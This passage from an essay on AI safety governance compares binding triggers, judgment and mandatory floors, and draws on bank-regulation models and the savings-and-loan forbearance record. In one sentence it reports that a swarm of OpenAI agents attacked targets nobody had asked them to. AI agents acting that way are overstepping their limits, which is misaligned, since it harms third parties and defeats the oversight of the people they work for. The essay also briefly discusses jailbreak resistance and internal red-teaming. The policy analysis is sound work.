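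Karnofsky would instead set ambitious but achievable targets, reasoning that a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. The main example is jailbreak resistance, where making the filters work required help from many departments, including those that handled complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without a public commitment, though it is unclear whether the result was worth the effort. A commenter on the post thinks it was not much of a success, estimating that someone could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours' work.

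The new policy puts such targets in a public roadmap without making them binding. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on October 6, 2026. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence beforehand, so the goal was probably not trivial. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and the goal did not require it to delay a product. A nonbinding target that required a delay would be a better test.

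Anthropic could also have kept its old commitment and used the escape clause later. GovAI argues that this would have encouraged the company to understate the extra risk from its models, and prefers that Anthropic openly admit it would not pause. But GovAI also expects that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

The commenter who doubted the jailbreak work reports telling Anthropic employees for years that the security requirements were unachievable and that the company would change them. The employees dismissed the warning. This supports Karnofsky's view that the requirements were unrealistic, but it also complicates the case for judgment, because the company that misjudged them now has more discretion. Another objection in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that a company has not committed to anything if it can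 change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that the revision took a year of hard work. The effort required made the commitment harder to change but did not prevent the company from changing it.

### When a regulator does better by waiting

In some economic models, a bank regulator who cares only about the public should sometimes practice forbearance, even though it can look like a lack of courage.

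In Morrison and White's 2013 model, depositors cannot see how good their regulator is at telling sound banks from weak ones. When the regulator closes a bank, depositors elsewhere infer that it may have approved other weak banks, and they withdraw money from sound ones. Quietly keeping the weak bank open can then do less harm than closing it. In Boot and Thakor's model, by contrast, the regulator delays closure partly to protect its own reputation, and society is worse off.

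This defense carries over to AI only in part. AI developers have no depositors who might withdraw their money from one developer because another has paused. The nearest equivalent is Karnofsky's fear that an alarm raised without good evidence would discredit later ones. Morrison and White's regulator also has to act in secret, which would be poorly suited to a safety policy that outsiders are supposed to check.

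Acharya and Yorulmazer's 2007 model concerns many banks failing together. If one bank fails, healthy banks can buy its business and run it well, so closing it does little damage. If most banks fail at once, few buyers have the money and skill to take over, and rescuing some of the banks becomes the better choice. A rule that closed every failing bank would do unnecessary damage in that case.

Several AI developers could cross the same threshold in the same month, after hospitals and power companies had come to depend on their models. If only one developer were shut down, its customers would switch to another, but they could have no replacement if all of them were shut down. A sensible regulator would want some freedom to treat the two cases differently.

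But the banks in the model expect to be rescued if they fail together, so they make similar investments, which makes a joint failure more likely. AI developers could likewise neglect their safeguards because they believe no government would stop them all. Leniency is the right decision once the crisis has arrived, but expecting it makes the crisis more likely, as in the flood-plain problem. The model therefore supports judgment but also shows this drawback.

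### The example with imperfect warnings

As in the earlier worked example, 10 percent of models are dangerous, a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 unless the company pauses, and a pause costs 40. Now suppose that the automatic trigger makes mistakes, missing 20 percent of the dangerous models and firing for 20 percent of the safe ones.

Dangerous models that get through then make up 2 percent of all models and cause an expected loss of 20. The trigger pauses 26 percent of all models, 8 percent rightly and 18 percent wrongly, which adds 10.4 and brings the total expected loss to 30.4.

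A person who knows the model well might do better. Suppose this person misses only 10 percent of dangers, raises false alarms for 5 percent of safe models, and pauses after every warning. The expected loss then falls to 15.4, about half that of the trigger.

| Policy | Share of models paused | Loss from pauses | Loss from missed dangers | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
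| Always pause | 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Automatic trigger | 26% | 10.4 | 20 | 30.4 |
| Better-informed person who acts on every warning | 13.5% | 5.4 | 10 | 15.4 |

Reinterpretation could also weaken the trigger. If pressure on the testers raised the trigger's miss rate from 20 to 30 percent, its expected loss would rise to 40, no better than pausing every model.

The better-informed person will pause only if they would bear enough of the harm themselves. After one of their warnings, the chance of danger is two thirds, so continuing has an expected loss of about 667. If they bear the whole loss of 40 from pausing, they will pause only when their share of the 667 is more than 40, which is about 6 percent. Below that share they never pause, however good their information, and the expected loss is 100.

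The company in the earlier example bore 20 percent of the harm and continued because it knew only that the chance of danger was 10 percent. If it received one of these warnings, it would pause, because it would then expect to lose 133 by continuing. Good information can therefore partly substitute for a rule. It also weakens the competition argument, because after a warning even pausing alone is worthwhile unless a rival is more than 94 percent likely to cause the same harm anyway.

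But a large enough disaster could push a company's share of the harm below 6 percent. If a company worth 50 causes 1,000 in harm, it can lose at most 5 percent of that total, and other people bear the rest. The case for judgment over triggers is therefore stronger when the decision-maker has much better information and would suffer more of the harm.

A supporter of triggers can reply that the example assumes the decision-maker obeys every warning. In practice, people have to interpret ambiguous results and admit what they mean. If the better-informed person explains away about 18 percent of the warnings, the expected loss rises to 30.4, which eliminates the advantage over the trigger.

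Karnofsky would answer that people are more candid when an admission does not automatically stop the company, and this is probably true of what they write in a risk report. But even without the rule, a company would still lose 40 by pausing, so one that bears less than 6 percent of the harm could report the danger with complete honesty and then carry on.

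## The case for a mandatory floor with judgment above it

A commitment can set a minimum response that nobody may waive, known as a mandatory floor, and leave anything stricter to judgment. This guards against a manager ignoring a good warning but doesn't tie the manager to a single plan. An early version came from two economists who thought bank supervisors had waited too long.

### From "may act" to "must act"

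In the late 1980s Benston and Kaufman proposed a scheme for banks called structured early intervention. They argued that part of the problem was deposit insurance, which had removed a natural deadline for closing failing banks. Uninsured depositors force a failing bank to close by withdrawing their money, but insured depositors have no reason to hurry, so the regulator can delay. In the early 1980s the regulator of savings and loan institutions put off closing failing ones, partly by lowering the capital it required them to hold.

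The proposal restored the deadline in steps. As a bank's capital fell, supervisors could at first choose to restrict the bank, then had to restrict it, and finally had to sell or close it while it still had some capital.

Suppose, with made-up thresholds, that a bank has loans worth 100 and deposits of 92, so its capital is 8. When bad loans reduce the capital to 5, the supervisor may stop the bank from paying dividends. At 3, the supervisor must stop dividends and growth. Below 2, the supervisor must close the bank or find a buyer. The loans are then still worth almost 94, enough to repay the depositors. If the supervisor waited until capital reached zero, any further loss would fall on the insurer. The owners can also see each step coming, so they have a reason to raise new capital early. Congress enacted a version of the scheme in 1991.

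Such a scheme can let supervisors use their judgment to be stricter than the rule requires, but not to justify forbearance. If they suspect fraud at a bank with a healthy ratio, they may treat it as weaker than the ratio suggests, but they may not treat a bank as stronger because its managers have a persuasive recovery plan.

An AI developer could copy this by setting a warning level at which it may restrict a model and a higher level at which it must. But a bank often loses its capital over months, while a single training run could carry a model past both levels at once. The developer would therefore need to have the mandatory response ready before the run began.

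### What the floor is worth

In the earlier example with imperfect warnings, the automatic trigger had an expected loss of 30.4. A better-informed person who acted on every warning had an expected loss of 15.4, but one who ignored every warning had an expected loss of 100. Now suppose the company must pause whenever the trigger fires, and the person can order extra pauses but cannot cancel any.

If the trigger and the person make mistakes independently, only 2 percent of the dangerous models get past both, so the loss from missed dangers falls to 2. The company pauses more often, for 31.4 percent of all models, and the loss from pausing is 12.6. The total loss is 14.6, slightly lower than with the person alone.

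The trigger's mistakes would probably overlap with the person's, because both rely on much the same tests. If the trigger also makes every mistake the person makes, the total is 20.8.

| Policy | Expected loss if the person acts on every warning | Expected loss if the person ignores every warning |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment alone | 15.4 | 100 |
| Floor plus judgment, independent mistakes | 14.6 | 30.4 |
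| Floor plus judgment, fully overlapping mistakes | 20.8 | 30.4 |

With overlapping mistakes, the floor increases the expected loss by 5.4 if the person is conscientious and reduces it by 69.6 if the person isn't. The floor is therefore worth having if the chance that the person will ignore the warnings is more than about 7 percent. The chance is probably higher than that at a company with a finished model to sell, because the company has an incentive to release it.

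The calculation assumes that the company obeys the trigger and that the floor doesn't change how much people do above it. A floor set too low could backfire, as a weak minimum did in Laufer and colleagues' model, if managers treated it as all that anyone expected of them.

### Breaking the rule at a price

Obeying even a well-chosen floor would sometimes do more harm than good, for example if it meant shutting down models that hospitals depend on. Lohmann studied a similar problem for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government that controls monetary policy is tempted to create inflation to raise employment briefly. It can resist the temptation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will do too little in a severe slump.

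In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the central banker only by accepting a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty would outweigh the gain from overruling, so the government leaves the banker alone. In a severe slump the gain would be larger than the penalty, so the banker gives way just enough to keep the government from stepping in. The best penalty is above zero but low enough that the government could accept it in some circumstances.

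This kind of escape clause doesn't require anyone to define an emergency in advance. Under Lohmann's approach, a developer could break the rule for any reason but would face a penalty, whereas Karnofsky's 2024 clause imposed none.

If a company may break the rule by paying a fee to the public, the fee should equal the part of the expected harm that falls on other people. In the first worked example, continuing had an expected loss of 100 for society, of which the company bore 20, so the right fee is 80. A pause cost the company 40. With a fee of 80, continuing costs it 100, so it pauses. With a fee of 10, continuing costs it only 30, so it pays and continues. If an emergency raised the cost of pausing to 150, the company would pay the 80 and continue, which is also best for society. With a fee of 1,000, it would pause even in the emergency.

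For AI, nobody knows that figure precisely, but the maximum fine of $1 million under California's law is almost certainly far below it. The fee also works badly if the emergency hurts the hospitals much more than the company, because the company would then obey the rule when it should break it. A public authority would therefore need its own power to lift the restriction.

### Building a floor that holds

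Graded steps make the first trigger easier to obey, which reduces the pressure Karnofsky described to find that no model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the first step costs the company 5 and removes half the danger. The company's own expected loss from the model falls from 20 to 10, so it gains by taking the step even without a rule. Its testers then have little reason to explain the evidence away. A full pause can wait for stronger evidence, but it needs its own trigger, or the company could stay on the first step indefinitely.

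When the evidence is ambiguous, the default should instead be to pause unless the company can show publicly that continuing is safe enough. The company would then have to pause after an inconclusive biology test. Publishing the argument lets outside scientists challenge it and makes it awkward for the company to argue the opposite later. Some evidence about pathogens would be too dangerous to publish, so someone with access to it would have to check that part. This default suits short or partial restrictions better than long ones, since Karnofsky's main fear was a pause of several years on evidence that convinced nobody.

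An outside body can make the decision instead of the company's executives. But officials have their own reasons to delay, as Ohio's did with Home State Savings Bank.

A time limit addresses this delay. If the outside body has not ruled within, say, 30 days, the restriction takes effect without a ruling. If the company could instead proceed after 30 days, it would gain by answering the body's questions slowly.

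### Amodei's waiting period and power to block

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed several of these devices in late 2026. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

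The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and those countries would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, are supposed to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. This gives outsiders much better evidence for a determination, but it does not oblige anyone to act on that evidence.

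The second essay, published on November 30, outlines possible legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

Its waiting period is the closest of these proposals to a floor with judgment above it. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The law would set this minimum, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially but not shorten it. The restriction would also be a fairly light burden, because the company could still sell the model in the meantime.

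The release condition is weaker because the wait ends when the time runs out unless the agency steps in, even if no one has shown that the model is safe. A cautious agency could use those weeks to investigate, but if the agency did nothing, every model would go through on schedule.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public". An administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. In Benston and Kaufman's terms, this power lets the government act but does not require it to. Under a further principle, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. This comes closer to "must act". How much it would require depends on where lawmakers set the thresholds and how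 they define "matching".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, "floor" also refers to a federal minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that states should be free to set stricter rules than a federal law in most areas. Companies that comply with the law would also remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. That liability would give a company some reason to do more than the minimum, although Mowshowitz doubts that it is enough on its own.

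### How much time the wait would buy

Lifland reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A rule that covered only "significantly" better models would probably cause a shorter delay, since a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

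Anthropic's voluntary wait lasts 14 days, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during that delay. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short restriction on every new model can achieve more than a single longer one.

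Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, and six waits of 14 days total only 84 days. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

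The voluntary wait is also easy to end. Parekh notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models do. If "frontier" means the best model from any company, a rival's release could also exempt Anthropic's next model. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may grow over time.

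Lifland supports the government's power to block models but expects disputed judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid them. He would still rather have the government weigh a model's risks and benefits than the company that built it. He favors limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research rather than setting capability thresholds. Computing power is probably easier to measure than capability, so such a limit would leave less to interpretation.

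### OpenAI's successive thresholds

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

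Like a presumption of pausing, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. The rule would also apply to every leading laboratory, which answers the objection that one developer would be pausing alone.

But the proposal does not set a first threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but they would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Someone would therefore have to work out at what perplexity score people would lose that ability.

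The limits could also loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. That is sensible if people become better at supervising AI. But if "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model could raise the limit for the next. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little harsh on a short post that offers a starting point for shared standards, but no developer could violate the limit as it stands because nobody has specified it.

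OpenAI had left similar gaps before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that the company made around the middle of the year. Most of what the plan needed did not yet exist, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments, and policymakers would have had to do much of that work. OpenAI's evaluator could not block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would have let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests.

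| Part | Waiting period | Government power to block | Limits at successive thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Model capability | Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Perplexity, with the first threshold based on whether people can monitor the model |
| Threshold | "Significantly greater capabilities" | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | No figure |
| Determination | Probably a government agency | Government, through a set process | Nobody named |
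| Response | No use of the model to improve future frontier models | Government may stop release, training or internal use | No progress past the threshold |
| Release condition | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | Risk becomes acceptable | "Sufficient" safeguards |
| Rule for amendment | Agency may lengthen the wait | Legislation, with states free to be stricter in most areas | Limits evolve as safety methods and human abilities improve |

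The waiting period has a set response and minimum length, but its threshold still needs a definition. The other two proposals depend on words similar to "adequate" in the policy of Larkfield, the fictional developer. If a government could block models, someone outside the company would at least have the authority to interpret those words.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics distrust the proposals because of who is making them. In October 2025, before either essay, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks complained that Anthropic was encouraging state laws that hurt startups. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that the company's support for regulation attracts this accusation. According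 to Parekh, the heads of several rival companies backed that essay's plan within hours, but Washington then called it a hoax.

The rules in the November essay would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt. But a challenger would have to start paying for licensed tests and embedded evaluators just as it was catching up, and the established companies could afford those costs more easily.

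For the waiting period, whether the charge holds depends on how lawmakers define "significantly greater capabilities." If they compared each new model with the same company's previous one, challengers would have to wait as long as the leader, which would help the leader stay ahead. If they compared each new model with the best one from any company, mainly the leader would have to wait while the others caught up. Anthropic would have trouble using the second definition to protect itself from competition.

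Capture could also happen later, if the agency came to depend on the companies for staff and expertise. It might then never lengthen the wait, but the law would still impose the minimum. The agency might also never block a model, and it would not have to if the law provided only that the government "may" do so.

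## Forbearance in the savings and loan crisis and the cost of delay

In the 1980s, American savings and loan regulators could close an insolvent institution, but nothing forced them to do it promptly. At the end of 1982, 415 federally insured institutions were insolvent and still open, and three years later there were 705. The cleanup eventually cost about $153 billion, and taxpayers bore most of it.

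Forbearance in the savings and loan crisis seems to be weaker evidence that discretion leads to delay than it first appears. Some of the money had already been lost before regulators began to delay, and another federal agency was lenient with similar lenders and got quite good results.

### How rising interest rates made lenders insolvent

A savings and loan took short-term deposits and lent the money in fixed-rate home mortgages that lasted decades. It profited as long as it paid less on deposits than it earned on mortgages. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to bring down inflation, and by May 1981 short-term interest rates had risen above 16 percent.

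Suppose an institution has mortgages of 100 that pay 8 percent, deposits of 95, and capital of 5. If it pays depositors 5 percent, it has 3.25 a year left for running costs and profit. If it must pay them 12 percent, it loses 3.4 a year before running costs and runs out of capital in about 18 months, even if every borrower pays on time.

At market prices the institution is insolvent much sooner. Nobody will pay full price for a loan at 8 percent when new loans pay far more. In an example from FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* (1997), such a loan loses a fifth of its value. (The FDIC is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured banks but not, at that time, savings and loans.)

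| | Before rates rise | Just after, in the accounts | Just after, at market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Deposits | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Capital | 5 | 5 | -15 |

Regulators relied on the accounts, which showed capital of 5 when the true figure was minus 15. Reported capital was a lagging indicator, so it changed only after the danger had arrived.

The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which leaves out assets that exist only on paper, fell from 5.3 percent of total assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. The count of 415 insolvent institutions is based on this measure. Kane and Yu point out that many more would have been insolvent at market prices.

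### What the regulators did

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised the industry and ran its deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). FSLIC had $6.3 billion in reserves at the end of 1982, but a national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent institutions in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion.

The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing hundreds of institutions. Many officials also believed that the insolvencies were only "on paper" and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Board therefore lowered its capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. New institutions needed even less, and one with $2 million of capital could have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year.

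The Board also widened the definition of capital. An institution that sold a loan at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and list the remaining loss as an asset. It could also count as capital a rise in the value of its offices and the certificates it issued to the FSLIC, which usually paid for them with promissory notes instead of cash.

The most far-reaching change concerned mergers. Suppose a healthy institution takes over one with loans worth 80 and deposits of 100. The buyer records the gap of 20 as an asset called goodwill and gradually writes it off as an expense. It also records 20 of income as the loans return to their full value, usually over about ten years. When goodwill was also written off over ten years, the two entries canceled out. In July 1982 the Board let institutions take up to 40 years to write off goodwill. The buyer could then record income of 2 a year against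 an expense of 0.5, so taking over an insolvent institution produced a reported profit of 1.5 a year. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's capital as measured under the Board's rules.

These rules made it harder for the Board to act later, because it based enforcement on its own measure of capital. At the end of 1984, 71 institutions were insolvent under the Board's rules, compared with 695 by tangible capital. The FDIC describes the Board as trapped by its own policies, since it had to wait for its lenient measure to show insolvency before acting.

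The Board was also short of staff. Its examiners earned about $25,000 on average in 1984, compared with almost $38,000 at the Federal Reserve, and it generally had only five enforcement lawyers. When it tried to restrain the fastest-growing institutions that year, the industry, the administration and important members of Congress bitterly opposed the effort.

This weakens the case against discretion somewhat. A rule requiring the Board to close every insolvent institution would have run into the same shortage of money, because the insurer had $6.3 billion and the bill was $25 billion. Such a rule might still have helped by making the shortage obvious and forcing Congress to choose openly between paying and changing the law, a choice that the Board's accounting rules let everyone put off.

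### Why insolvent owners take large risks

Suppose the institution in the table stays open with its hole of 15. The owner's stake is already worthless. A safe investment that earns 5 would reduce the hole to 10 and still leave the owner with nothing.

Now suppose the institution takes in 50 of new deposits and lends it all to a property developer. The loan has a 30 percent chance of returning 70 and a 70 percent chance of returning 30. On average it returns 42, so it is a bad loan. But if it succeeds, the institution has assets of 150 and deposits of 145, and the owner gains 5. If it fails, the shortfall grows to 35 and the insurer pays. The loan therefore gives the owner an expected gain of 1.5 and raises the insurer's expected loss from 15 to 24.5.

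Because its deposits are insured, the institution can attract as much money as it wants for such loans by paying a slightly higher interest rate.

Congress and several states made such gambles easier. New laws in 1980 and 1982 let savings and loans lend developers the full appraised value of a project, and the 1980 law raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. From 1982 to 1985 the industry's assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice the rate at banks. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

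Fast growth also hid the losses. A developer might ask for $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest, with a $40,000 fee. The lender would add the fee and the $240,000 of interest to the loan, making it $1.28 million, and pay itself both from the loan. It could book the fee as income at once, although the developer had not yet paid anything. At the fastest-growing institutions, loan fees accounted for nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

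Careful lenders suffered as well. Insolvent institutions in Texas bid so hard for deposits that even strong banks there had to pay about half a percentage point more interest than banks elsewhere. Kane called the insolvent institutions "zombies". Kane and Yu argue that these institutions drained the profits of healthy ones and weakened the whole industry that the FSLIC insured.

Benston and Carhill found that many troubled institutions avoided excessive risks between 1985 and 1989. Such institutions do have an incentive to gamble, but some managers are cautious by habit or hope to keep their jobs. A regulator who leaves hundreds of insolvent institutions open can face a very large bill even if only some of them gamble.

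### How much the waiting cost

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost of the 1,043 institutions that failed from 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion, or 81 percent, and the industry paid the rest. The total is the money put into the cleanup, minus what was left over, plus tax breaks for the buyers of failed institutions and some extra borrowing costs.

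The cost estimate leaves out most of the interest on what the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut compare this to buying a house for $100,000 with a 30-year mortgage. The payments may add up to more than $300,000, but the house still costs $100,000. Some published totals for the crisis were as high as $500 billion, partly because they counted the interest.

The whole crisis cost $152.9 billion, and only part of that came from delay. In June 1991 the Congressional Budget Office tried to measure that part. Its study covered 1,130 institutions that regulators had closed, sold or merged at public expense since 1980, or probably would by the end of 1991. On average they had been insolvent for 38 months before regulators dealt with them.

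*Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, gives the results in 1990 dollars. The institutions cost $127 billion, but would have cost $61 billion if regulators had acted when each first became insolvent by tangible capital. Delay added $66 billion, slightly more than half of the total.

The other $61 billion matters just as much for the design of triggers, because those losses already existed when the accounts first showed insolvency. A regulator who perfectly obeyed an automatic trigger set at zero capital in the accounts would still have faced almost half the bill. Avoiding more of it would have required a higher threshold or a measure that detected losses sooner.

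DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, criticize the study for assuming that an institution's losses had the same causes when it became insolvent as when regulators closed it, though the causes had probably changed from interest rates to bad loans. They also criticize it for ignoring the interest the government saved by paying later. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, for example, allowing for this would reduce the cost of delay from $66 billion to roughly $56 billion.

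The study also left out institutions that recovered, which makes waiting look worse than it was. About 345 institutions that were solvent in 1991 had been insolvent at some point in the 1980s. But the Budget Office expected 70 percent of them to fail eventually, and allowing for the rest lowered its estimate by only $1.5 billion.

DeGennaro and Thomson studied the 952 institutions that fell short of the capital rules at the end of 1979, whether or not they later failed. From estimates of the market value of each one's assets and debts, they calculated that closing all of them in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion. By July 1992, 532 had closed or had merged into institutions that later closed. The 361 that closed as independent institutions cost $49.7 billion, or $20.3 billion discounted to 1980 values. Even without counting any costs from the others, that is more than twice the estimated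 cost of closing all 952 in 1980.

Discounting removes more than half of the apparent cost, so comparing the $25 billion estimate for early 1983 directly with the final bill is misleading. At 9 percent interest, $25 billion in 1983 is equivalent to about $50 billion eight years later. The gap is still large after this adjustment.

The answer also depends on when the comparison begins. Benston and Carhill concluded that forbearance from 1985 to 1989 turned out to be profitable for taxpayers. Kane and Yu used the same data source and found that the cost of delay rose on average over those years, though not in every year. They also quote the economist Lawrence White's view that by 1986 it was too late to cut the losses by much. These findings are easier to reconcile if most of the bad loans dated from 1983 and 1984, because a regulator deciding in 1986 would then have had less left to save.

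### The bet on interest rates

Kane estimated that the FSLIC already faced hidden losses of more than $100 billion in 1982, and a former chairman of the Bank Board later gave Congress a similar figure. These estimates are plausible. The industry had $640 billion of assets at the end of 1981, 78 percent of them mortgages. If those mortgages had lost a fifth of their value, as in the table, the loss would have been about $100 billion.

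On this view, the crisis had run up most of its final cost before the worst of the delay began. But losses from high interest rates can reverse, and many did. Rates fell sharply in the second half of 1982, mortgages regained much of their value, and many traditional savings and loans returned to profit in 1983. The officials who had waited for lower rates got them, but by then many institutions were losing money in other ways. The FDIC considers risky development loans the most likely main cause of failures after 1982.

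The bet was also worse than it looked, because borrowers can refinance when rates fall, which reduces the lender's gain. When rates rise, they keep their cheap mortgages and the lender takes the full loss.

*Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that 445 savings institutions received forbearance between December 1982 and September 1986. This should have been a good time to wait, because interest rates were falling and the economy was recovering. Yet of the 222 institutions that were insolvent at the start under ordinary accounting rules, only 65 were independent and solvent by the end, and only 25 had capital above 3 percent.

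### Forbearance that worked better

Mutual savings banks, most of them in the Northeast, had the same problem of funding fixed-rate assets with short-term deposits. Their federal insurer was the FDIC. By early 1982 they were losing about 1.25 percent of their assets a year, and some weak banks in New York City were losing 3.5 percent.

The FDIC dealt with the worst cases first. According to the FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis*, mergers of 11 failing savings banks in the year to October 1982 cost it about $1.8 billion, or 12 percent of the banks' assets. In December 1982 it offered net worth certificates to some of the other savings banks. A bank that had lost money over six months gave the FDIC a certificate for part of the loss, and the FDIC gave it a promissory note for the same amount. No cash changed hands, but the bank could count the certificate as capital.

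This capital was no more real than the capital the Bank Board had created, but the conditions were different. Only banks whose losses did not come from mismanagement could apply, and they had to submit a business plan with a two-year budget and ways to cut expenses. The FDIC restricted their contracts with senior managers and did not let them try to grow out of their problems. Once a bank became profitable, it had to use a third of its operating income to retire the certificates, and after seven years the FDIC could demand repayment of the rest. The FDIC also monitored the banks constantly, according to *Other Resolution Alternatives*, an account of its methods.

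Twenty-nine banks with about $40 billion in assets took part, and 22 returned to profit. The other seven needed more help, which cost less than $420 million, or about 4 percent of their assets. By the end of 1988, all but three of the 29 had retired their certificates.

The comparison between 4 percent and 12 percent makes the program look more effective than it was. The FDIC had already merged the weakest banks, and interest rates had fallen, before the first certificate was issued. Two banks counted as successes also failed later. One of them, Dollar Dry Dock, cost about $357 million in 1992, nearly as much as the seven earlier cases combined. The FDIC attributes both failures to what the banks did after they left the program, which is probably right, since they had retired their certificates more than four years before they failed.

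Regulators were lenient with two other groups of banks. In 1986 they began letting well-managed farm and energy banks operate for several years with less capital than usual, and most of these banks survived. They had been much gentler with the largest American banks after Mexico stopped paying its debts in 1982. As the Cato Institute pointed out, the top nine had lent Mexico, Brazil and Argentina more than their combined equity capital. Writing off those loans at once would have made the group insolvent. Regulators instead gave the banks years to build reserves out of other profits, and most of them survived too.

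The large banks are a weak argument for forbearance in general. They had profitable businesses that could gradually absorb the losses, whereas an insolvent savings and loan often had no other source of income. Closing most of the country's largest banks at once would also have been far more dangerous than closing one, and Acharya and Yorulmazer's model supports leniency in that situation. The rescue also had a drawback that the survival figures don't capture. The Cato Institute quotes an officer of a large New York bank who said lenders were confident that a bailout would come if they lent too much.

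### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

The FDIC acknowledges that a lucky fall in interest rates helped the savings banks a great deal. But savings and loans held similar mortgages and also benefited from it, so the fall in rates cannot explain why they did so much worse.

Limits on growth are a better explanation. In the earlier example, the owner needed 50 in new deposits to make the gamble. A bank that cannot grow can still make bad loans, but only as fast as its old loans are repaid. When the Board finally restricted growth after Empire failed, the industry's growth rate fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985. The national commission on the crisis attributed the FDIC's better results in part to growth limits and to the agency's lighter use of accounting devices.

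Supervision probably mattered as much, because regulators had to choose the banks and enforce the limits. The FDIC could turn away a bad applicant because it had the money to pay for a merger. The Bank Board often didn't have enough money to do the same.

Ownership may account for some of the difference. A mutual savings bank has no shareholders to profit if risky bets pay off, whereas savings and loans with shareholders held 64 percent of their industry's assets by 1986. Many savings banks later issued shares and made riskier loans, and a number of these banks failed when New England's property market collapsed around 1990. Geography also helped the savings banks at first, since the property bust reached Texas several years before the Northeast.

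There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed. The safest conclusion is that forbearance worked best where the regulator picked borrowers with sound loans and stopped them from growing while they recovered, and that even then success depended partly on luck.

### Promises of later recovery

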